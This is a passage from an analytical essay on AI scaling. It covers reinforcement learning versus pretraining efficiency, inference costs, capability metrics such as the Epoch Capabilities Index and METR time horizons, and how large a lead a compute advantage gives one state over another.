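Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has made the most detailed case that RL is a poor substitute for pretraining. RL improves a model's answers at a given length and teaches the model to use much longer chains of thought well. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its probable base model, nicknamed Sonnet 3.6. He drew a trend line through the newer model's scores at different lengths and measured how far the older model fell below it. That distance is the gain from RL at equal length.

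| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This account is useful for showing who pays, because users have to buy the extra tokens for every query. It is less convincing about what caused the gains. By Ord's own description, RL made it worthwhile to write reasoning chains up to thirty times longer, so most of the improvement needed both the training and the tokens.

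Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares the slopes of OpenAI's two charts. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised o1's accuracy only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference. The same gain therefore takes twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute as in inference, and going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. A later OpenAI chart is consistent with this estimate. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, from early versions of o1 to the finished o3.

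To include pretraining in the comparison, Ord used two earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute has about the same effect as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. The table shows the increases that produce equal gains. The first two pretraining figures aren't in the essay but follow from the same ratios.

| Gain | RL compute | Inference compute | Pretraining compute |
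|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3, at equal reasoning length | 10× | 3× | about 2× |
| 20% to 80% on a reasoning benchmark | 10,000× | 100× | about 20× |
| One GPT generation | 1,000,000× | 1,000× | 100× |

The last column has the weakest support, because one of the two estimates behind it comes from a study of board games. It also conflicts with Epoch AI's view, described in the previous section, that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Ord's ratios imply that tripling RL compute would help only about as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 1.4.

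Ord still agrees that RL was cheap at first, because it started so small. If RL compute grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total training bill rises by 9%. Another tenfold increase, to parity with pretraining, raises the bill by about 80%. The next multiplies it by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL compute had already grown a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training, and expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase. In a preprint the next month, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord allowed for a further increase of 10 or 100 times.

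There is also a theoretical reason to expect RL to be inefficient. Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that pretraining gives a model about 3 bits of information per token. In RL, a pass-or-fail task gives at most one bit, and only after the model has finished. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a task that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and a hundredth of that for one that takes a million.

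These are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord notes that knowing whether a proof worked may be worth far more than knowing the next word of a careless internet comment, and that graders can award partial credit. He guesses that RL produces large gains on the tasks that companies train for and much smaller gains elsewhere.

### What sets the ceiling

Ord was reading slopes off a handful of points on a company's promotional charts. Khatri and colleagues, most of them working at Meta, ran experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. The share it got right, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

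R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is RL compute, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. RL can therefore be about as predictable as pretraining, at least with a stable recipe.

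The curve also flattens quickly. Khatri and colleagues report a B of about 2 for their full recipe, ScaleRL. At that value, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes only nine times the compute, and any further compute can add at most the remaining 10%. Their runs repeated the same 50,000 or so problems many times, so fresh problems might have delayed the flattening.

Developers can raise the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and a different formula for updating the model also raised it. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score. Many other popular adjustments mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling.

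Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, surpassed the small one with a sixth as much RL compute. RL therefore works better on larger models with more pretraining, which helps explain why OpenAI returned to building bigger base models once it became harder to get RL gains with little compute.

Newer work makes it less certain that the flattening always comes so soon. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis to their own RL runs, and both fitted almost perfectly. When they continued training to nearly twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. They also cite Meta's report that its Muse Spark model showed straight-line gains during RL. A company that has seen only the middle of its curve can't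 easily tell how close the ceiling is.

The same experiments give some support to Ord's worry about breadth. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other subjects one improved while the other got worse.

They also compared one attempt with 1,024 attempts per problem. On most mathematics tests, RL made the first attempt more likely to succeed, but the model solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts than it had before RL. In those cases, RL mostly reduced the need for repeated attempts. On BoxNet, a task the Qwen model rarely solved before RL, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. So RL can increase what a model solves within a realistic number of attempts, particularly where the model started out weak.

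### Do the inference costs last?

The main reply to Ord is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Epoch accepts that RL gains come largely through longer outputs, but objects that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin and that methods have probably improved since o3. On comparable tests, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek's R1. If OpenAI has doubled its slope in the same way, the 10,000-fold increase falls to a hundredfold, and RL scales as well as inference. The objection to Ord's number is fair, but the ScaleRL runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, and a steeper curve still has a ceiling.

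Epoch AI's stronger point is that the price of a given ability falls fast. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but that took just eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year overall. Cheaper chips contribute, as does distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one's reasoning. At that rate, the thousandfold cost gap between o3 and a person on ARC-AGI puzzles would close in three to just over four years, while Forethought expected it to take five. Epoch AI concedes that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small distilled models, which tend to be brittle.

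Ryan Greenblatt makes a different objection in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A new model that uses eight times the tokens to do eight times the work has not become less competitive with human workers, since a person also charges more for an eight-hour job than for a one-hour job. The useful measure is therefore the AI's cost as a fraction of the human cost for the same task. Greenblatt suspects that this fraction mostly held steady in 2025, but the charts in the post use invented data to illustrate the idea.

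Ord had already tried to measure something close to this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI abilities. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. Dividing the model's cost for a task by the task's length gives an hourly rate that can be compared with a human software engineer's, which is about $120.

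At the task lengths where they were cheapest per hour, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. They cost far more near the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour. Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence because it covers few models and the prices used for OpenAI's models may be too high.

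Ord and Epoch AI can both be right because they measure different things. The newest abilities may get more expensive at launch even as last year's abilities get cheaper. If so, the leader would pay a lot to have new abilities early.

### How much training compute now goes to RL?

In May 2025 Josh You forecast for Epoch AI that RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every four months, as it had between o1 and o3. At that rate it would match the compute used in the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as overall training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow.

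There was little evidence on how much compute reinforcement learning (RL) used. One estimate was that RL for DeepSeek's R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of its pretraining compute. That was probably too high. Khatri and colleagues put RL for R1-Zero, a closely related DeepSeek model, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

RL compute has almost certainly stopped growing tenfold every four months. Starting from the R1 estimate for January 2025, that rate would have brought it to 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by September 2026, about sixty times the rough estimate of 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra. Even if the R1 figure was five times too high, RL alone would have needed more than ten times Astra's estimated compute.

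At xAI, the amounts of compute used for RL and pretraining may have converged sooner than You expected. A chart in the July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

For those three companies, the evidence from 2026 is indirect. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, as saying that RL had grown from under a quarter to more than half of the company's training work in six months. That figure is a share of one supplier's work, not of anyone's compute. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year.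 Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by a marketing agency, says that post-training has overtaken pretraining at the leading laboratories, but its clearest example is Composer 1.5 from the coding company Cursor, which isn't one of those laboratories.

It is plausible but unproven that RL's share of training compute is near half at the leading American companies. The share also depends on whether one counts operations or chip time. During RL, chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which uses them less efficiently than pretraining does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5–20% of a chip's peak performance and pretraining 15–35%. If a company splits its operations evenly between the two, RL may therefore occupy its chips for about twice as long as pretraining.

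You's suggestion that progress would slow after the convergence is harder to check, since larger pretraining runs came back in 2026.

### From one good model to many running copies

Governments have mostly focused on training compute. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* notes that the EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and that California's AI safety law also relies on a compute threshold. These thresholds don't account for how many copies of a finished model run or how long each one reasons.

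Suppose two states have equally good models and one has ten times as many chips. Either can use a large share of its chips on a single important problem, so their best answers may be about equally good. But when they have thousands of problems, the state with more chips can either do ten times as many tasks at the same quality or do the same number with ten times as much reasoning on each. By Ord's rule of thumb, the extra reasoning could raise a 50% success rate to 80%.

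Demand for this kind of work is already large. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62% in one month. The top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. At the median rate, a thousand people would use $2.4 million worth a day, and a government that wanted the same level of use for its scientists, programmers and intelligence analysts would need enough chips to run the agents.

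Better software and hardware let AI companies do more with the available computing power. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Leading companies can also expand by taking a larger share of existing chips, since Epoch AI reports that much of the world's AI compute still goes to others. As their share rises, their growth will depend more on how many new chips factories can make.

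If the cost of a given ability keeps falling by a factor of five to ten each year, a state with a tenth of the leader's chips could, in 12 to 17 months, run as many copies of today's best system as the leader can run now, provided it gets the same improvements. By then the leader will have better systems and more chips. Until then, the state with fewer chips might match the leader on one difficult proof, but if both used agents to search millions of programs for security flaws, it would check about a tenth as many.

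## Does a small gain on a metric mean a small gain in what AI can do?

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the basis of the original ChatGPT), about 0.91 for GPT-4, and less than 0.8 for the company's newest models. These losses are in natural logarithms, so GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and the newest models at least 45%. Few people would guess from these numbers that GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, that GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought, or that their successors would transform mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

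Models can also improve while loss barely changes, as happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Someone judging by loss alone would conclude that models barely improved from 2023 to 2025 and then improved very rapidly in 2026. OpenAI measures this loss on text from its own codebase, so it may not reflect how well the models predict other text.

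### What a test score can hide

A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate it to ability with an S-shaped curve:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b sets how steeply the score rises, and σ ranges from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With α_b = 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, and three more one-unit improvements raise the score to 88%, 95% and 98%. Capability rises by the same amount each time, but the gain in score shrinks from 23 percentage points to 15, 7 and 3. If raw scores follow a straight line over time, models gain the same number of points each year, which can't last because scores can't exceed 100%.

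The curve is just as flat at the bottom, where a model can improve a lot before it solves anything. The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2025 that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models. They suspected that this estimate was too high, because most scores on the newest tests sat on the flat lower end of the curve, and Tier 4 scores rose quickly enough to suggest that they were right. Scores on the tier can now rise by at most 2.4 points, however much the next model improves.

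### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the ceiling by combining tests of different difficulty. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, fitted the curve above to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. Models don't all have to take every test, and harder benchmarks can still separate models that score near the maximum on easy ones. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

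If the ECI rises in a straight line over time, the odds of success on any given benchmark (right answers divided by wrong ones) grow by the same factor each year. The fit doesn't use release dates or compute, so it doesn't force the frontier to rise in a straight line.

In practice, the frontier has followed two trend lines, and the one for reasoning models is steeper. Epoch AI finds that the frontier for models without reasoning rose 6 points a year, from GPT-4's 126 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5's 138 in February 2025. The frontier for reasoning models has risen 14 points a year, from o1-mini's 137 in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5's 162 in June 2026. If we extend the reasoning line beyond the data, it reaches 165 or 166 in September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166.

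A few weeks earlier, progress could have appeared to plateau, since none of the models in Epoch AI's data from mid-June to mid-August had beaten Claude Fable 5. But one disappointing release, or even one disappointing summer, is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the 90% prediction interval for the next frontier model is about nine points wide, which is nearly eight months of progress.

A single number also doesn't show which tasks a model is relatively good or bad at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to score higher than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did the reverse.

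*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the deeper objection that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always means the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Without such a unit, we can't say that one improvement is bigger than another. For example, the step from 130 to 140 on the ECI may not be as large a gain in ability as the step from 150 to 160. This objection seems right, and it makes many arguments about "leaps" and "plateaus" impossible to settle. It applies much less to a lead measured in months, meaning how long ago the leader had the follower's current performance. Measuring that lead only requires putting models in order, and stretching the scale doesn't change their order.

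### Tasks measured in hours

METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, the time people take to do a task. METR pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

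According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The two hours are also based on a newcomer or freelancer, and an employee who already knows the project might need much less time.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table shows some of these estimates alongside Epoch AI's scores.

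| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 5.3 hours |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points and the horizon grew about sixtyfold. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. Converted to the ECI, their formula implies that the horizon gets about 17% longer with each point. At 14 points a year, the horizon gets nearly nine times longer each year, doubling in just under four months. At the older pace of 6 points a year, it gets two and a half times longer each year.

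METR plots horizons on a logarithmic axis, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. The line has steepened. METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is the latest update. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from GPT-5's 3.6 hours to 40 hours in 13 months would require a doubling every 3.7 months, which is close to the reported rate, although METR changed the tasks in between.

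The estimate for any one model is much less certain than the trend across models. METR's January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Understanding AI points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that were hard enough to set an upper limit. METR now says that any measurement above 16 hours on that set is unreliable.

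Choices in the analysis affect the estimates more as fewer tasks remain that are too hard for the models. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The enlarged task set had already raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the idea to a different set of tasks and finds a similar doubling time of 4.8 months, but it gives GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours, four times METR's figure.

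### Why small errors matter on long tasks

Long tasks give a model many chances to go wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple model of this. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the chance of completing t steps without a mistake is p^t. The number of steps it completes with success rate s is then

H_s(p) = ln(s)/ln(p)

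For a success rate of one half, this gives the following lengths.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Accuracy rises by 9 percentage points, then 0.9, then 0.09 from one row to the next, yet the task gets ten times longer each time. When p is high, the horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A test with a thousand one-step questions could barely distinguish the last two rows.

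To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a list of five-letter words. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no outside knowledge or planning. All but the two smallest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested almost always got the first turn right, so they would have scored about the same on a one-turn test. But the larger models lasted many more turns before making a mistake. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

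The formula's assumption that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate therefore fails. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

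Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks in a single answer. With 80% accuracy required, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six additions when they had to give the total without reasoning first. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, the last two figures correspond to about 99.95% and 99.99% accuracy per step, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points made the feasible task five times longer.

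The formula also assumes that a model never fixes its mistakes, so it underestimates how long a task a model can complete in work such as programming, where an agent can run tests and fix what fails. If a model with 99% accuracy per step fixed nine out of ten of its errors, it would have a 50% chance of completing a task of about 693 steps, instead of 69.

In METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came only from random slips, almost all the tasks would have had mixed results. Many failures must therefore come from something the model can't do at all, and making fewer slips at each step won't fix those. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their adding task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The formula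 explains how horizons can grow quickly, but it can't be used to predict their rate of growth.

Longer horizons would still take a lot of compute if the error rate per step fell only as slowly as the reducible loss, to 70% of its previous value for each tenfold increase in compute. The horizon would then grow by only 43% per tenfold increase. METR's horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, while effective compute grows about twelvefold a year by Forethought's calculation, so success on METR's tasks has improved far faster than falling loss alone would predict. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are the obvious candidates to explain the difference, since they give a model practice and more chances to detect its own mistakes.

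### When a rival sets the standard

Some uses of AI have no fixed pass mark because the opponent is improving too. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero, a method by which a program learns a game by playing against itself. Jones rated the models with Elo, a system also used in chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts each one's chance of winning.

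Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the games, at both small and large budgets. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports power laws for playing strength in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and Checkers as well, at least over part of the range.

Jones credits Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with pointing out that a simple contest gives the same result. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time, whether it has two draws against one or two million against one million. Perhaps more compute mainly gives a program more strategies to choose from.

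On this measure, having a fixed multiple of an opponent's compute gives the same advantage as both sides scale up, whereas the gap in loss between the two models keeps shrinking. The advantage disappears only when the weaker side also approaches perfect play, and each step up in Hex board size multiplies the compute needed to get there by seven. Nobody knows how closely a contest such as cyber attack and defence resembles Hex. But if a capability matters mainly against an opponent who has it too, a score on a fixed test is a poor guide to its value.

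### Steady progress at a rising price

These charts have time on the horizontal axis, and developers have been multiplying their compute throughout the period shown. The straight lines therefore don't prove that returns aren't diminishing, although people often cite them as proof.

Suppose leading training runs grow fourfold a year, from 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁷ and then to 4 × 10²⁷, while the ECI rises 14 points each year. The first 14 points take an extra 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the next 14 take an extra 3 × 10²⁷, four times as much. Better methods supply part of each year's gain, so achieving the same gains through compute alone would take even more. Returns in ECI points per unit of compute are falling steeply, and the ECI will probably rise more slowly if the inputs stop multiplying.

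Progress over the same years looks quite different when measured in task length. If the horizon grows tenfold while training compute grows fourfold, task length per FLOP is higher than it was the year before. The horizon grows slightly less than proportionally to effective compute. How much a longer horizon helps depends on the user's work. Someone whose jobs all take an hour gains little when the horizon goes from a day to a week, while someone with a week-long project might have had no use for the older model.

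### Work without an answer key

All these scales rely mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the ECI and METR's horizons overstate how fast AI is improving at work in general.

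There is good evidence of a gap between gains on metrics and gains in what AI can do. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test with a set-up that hasn't been a focus of recent reinforcement learning, although the data from before reasoning models covered only about a year. In earlier work, METR found that success rates were substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did.

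METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real work is far messier than benchmarks and that forecasts based on METR's chart are becoming less accurate. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

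Fitting METR's kind of curve to those four numbers gives a 50% horizon of very roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October horizon is almost twenty times shorter than the work week on METR's tasks. The horizon on real work doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, so the gap was widening even though AI was quickly getting better at real work. At 80% reliability, the same curves give a horizon that barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16, which agrees with Naam's complaint about slow growth at that level. But 13 to 16 minutes is a long way to extrapolate from tasks of at least two hours.

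The main reply to the objection is that AI started from a lower level on open-ended work but is still improving at it. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the absolute time horizons were very different. How easily work can be checked also doesn't fully explain the gap. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, although code is easier to test than most work. Knowledge of a large existing system may matter as much as having a clear right answer.

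How much a state gains from the fast trend depends on what it wants AI to do. The steep curves are most likely to apply to tasks whose results a program can check, such as attacking a computer system or proving a theorem. A program can't check a judgment about a rival's intentions or a choice of research strategy in the same way, and a state that is ahead on the ECI may be no better off at those tasks.

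## How large a lead does a compute advantage buy?

On the tasks where AI does improve quickly with compute, a state with more chips should be ahead, and a short calculation gives an idea of how far. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's compute, both use the same methods, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g each year. The follower's effective compute is then 1/R of the leader's. Going back one year divides the leader's effective compute by g, and going back T years divides it by g^T. The leader was where the follower is now when g^T = R, so the lead in years is

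T = ln R / ln g

With R = 16 and g = 13, ln R is 2.77 and ln g is 2.56, so the lead is 1.08 years, or about 13 months. Counting doublings gives the same answer, because effective compute doubles every 3.2 months at thirteenfold annual growth, and a factor of 16 is four doublings.

The length of the lead does not depend on the exponent of the scaling law. The calculation compares only amounts of effective compute, and two models with the same amount should perform about equally well whether the curve is steep or nearly flat at that point. With a smaller exponent, each tenfold increase in compute would reduce the loss by less, but the lead would still be 13 months.

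| Compute ratio (R) | Lead if g = 13 | Lead if g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 8 | 10 months | 18 months |
| 16 | 13 months | 24 months |
| 50 | 18 months | 34 months |

These figures illustrate the formula and aren't forecasts. They show that even a large change in compute changes the lead by a modest number of months. If a leader with a sixteenfold advantage gives up half its compute, it loses about three months. Its progress stalls until growth replaces the lost compute, then continues at the old pace. ChinaTalk uses the same reasoning to argue that American labs could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than one might expect. For the same reason, it is hard to extend a lead by buying chips. Going from 13 months to 26 requires raising the compute advantage from 16-fold to 256-fold.

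Slower growth makes the lead longer. If methods stopped improving and only training compute kept growing, at about fourfold a year, the same sixteenfold advantage would give the leader 24 months. The follower would still be four doublings behind, so the gap in capability would be no larger, but each doubling would take six months instead of three.

The growth rate therefore matters as much as the ratio, and estimates of it differ. Forethought's estimate of twelvefold annual growth gives a lead of a bit over 13 months for a ratio of 16. Astral Codex Ten values a tenfold compute advantage at one to two years, which implies that effective compute grows only three- to tenfold a year. At thirteenfold growth, the same advantage is worth 11 months. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.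 At thirteenfold growth, a 12-month lead from compute alone would require a ratio of 13, and a 24-month lead would require a ratio of 169.

The formula also assumes that the follower gets new methods as soon as the leader does, that the ratio stays constant, and that the two differ only in effective compute. The last assumption often fails for individual companies, as it did for SpaceXAI. The formula is better suited to whole countries, where good and bad management partly average out.

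### A constant lead with a shrinking gap

The exponent returns when we ask how much better the leader's model is. On the loss curve L = 1.7 + 1070·C^(-0.155), with C now standing for effective compute, the difference between the two models is

gap = 1070·C^(-0.155) · (R^0.155 − 1)

where C is the leader's compute. For R = 16 the bracket equals 0.54, so the follower's reducible loss is always 54% higher than the leader's. But the reducible loss itself keeps falling, and the gap falls with it.

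| Leader's compute (FLOP) | Follower's compute (FLOP) | Gap in loss | Lead if g = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 6.25 × 10²³ | 0.077 | 13 months |
| 10²⁶ | 6.25 × 10²⁴ | 0.054 | 13 months |
| 10²⁷ | 6.25 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 13 months |
| 10²⁸ | 6.25 × 10²⁶ | 0.026 | 13 months |

At thirteenfold growth, both countries move down one row in just under 11 months, and the gap halves about every 21 months. This is also an illustration, because nobody has confirmed that the exponent holds at 10²⁸ FLOP.

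Gundlach and colleagues suggest judging how small such a gap is by how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5% risk of being wrong. The observer sees the text and the probabilities that both models gave to each token. The expected number of tokens needed is 2.65 divided by the gap, which is about 50 for a gap of 0.054 and about 70 for a gap of 0.038. A human reader would need far more text, but two or three sentences are enough in principle to distinguish models 13 months apart, so the gap is not yet negligible.

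### When the follower's budget stands still

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, published in July 2025, builds a broader argument on shrinking gaps. Gundlach and colleagues compare the frontier with a "meek" developer who always has $1,000 to spend on a training run. They assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, that better methods multiply its effect by another 2.8, and that spending at the frontier grows 3.57-fold. The meek developer benefits from the first two trends and the frontier from all three. Effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the frontier, close to the 13 used above. If both start with the same compute C₀, the gap in loss after t years is

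gap(t) = A·(3.9^t · C₀)^(-a) − A·(14^t · C₀)^(-a)

with A = 1070 and a = 0.155 as before. The gap widens at first because the frontier pulls away. Later it narrows, because the meek developer's model is also approaching the floor and the frontier has little left to gain. Setting the derivative to zero gives the turning point, which the paper calls the inflection time:

t* = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (a · ln 3.57)

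This comes to about 3.3 years. With the much smaller exponent that Kaplan and colleagues reported, the paper's estimate is about ten years. The time is counted from when the meek budget was last enough for a frontier model, which was around 2017 for $1,000.

The paper's constants also give the lead in time, which Gundlach and colleagues don't discuss. It is in the last column here.

| Years since the start | Ratio of spending | Gap in loss | Lead in time |
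|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3.3 | about 70 | 0.20 | 19 months |
| 5 | about 580 | 0.18 | 29 months |
| 10 | about 340,000 | 0.09 | 58 months |

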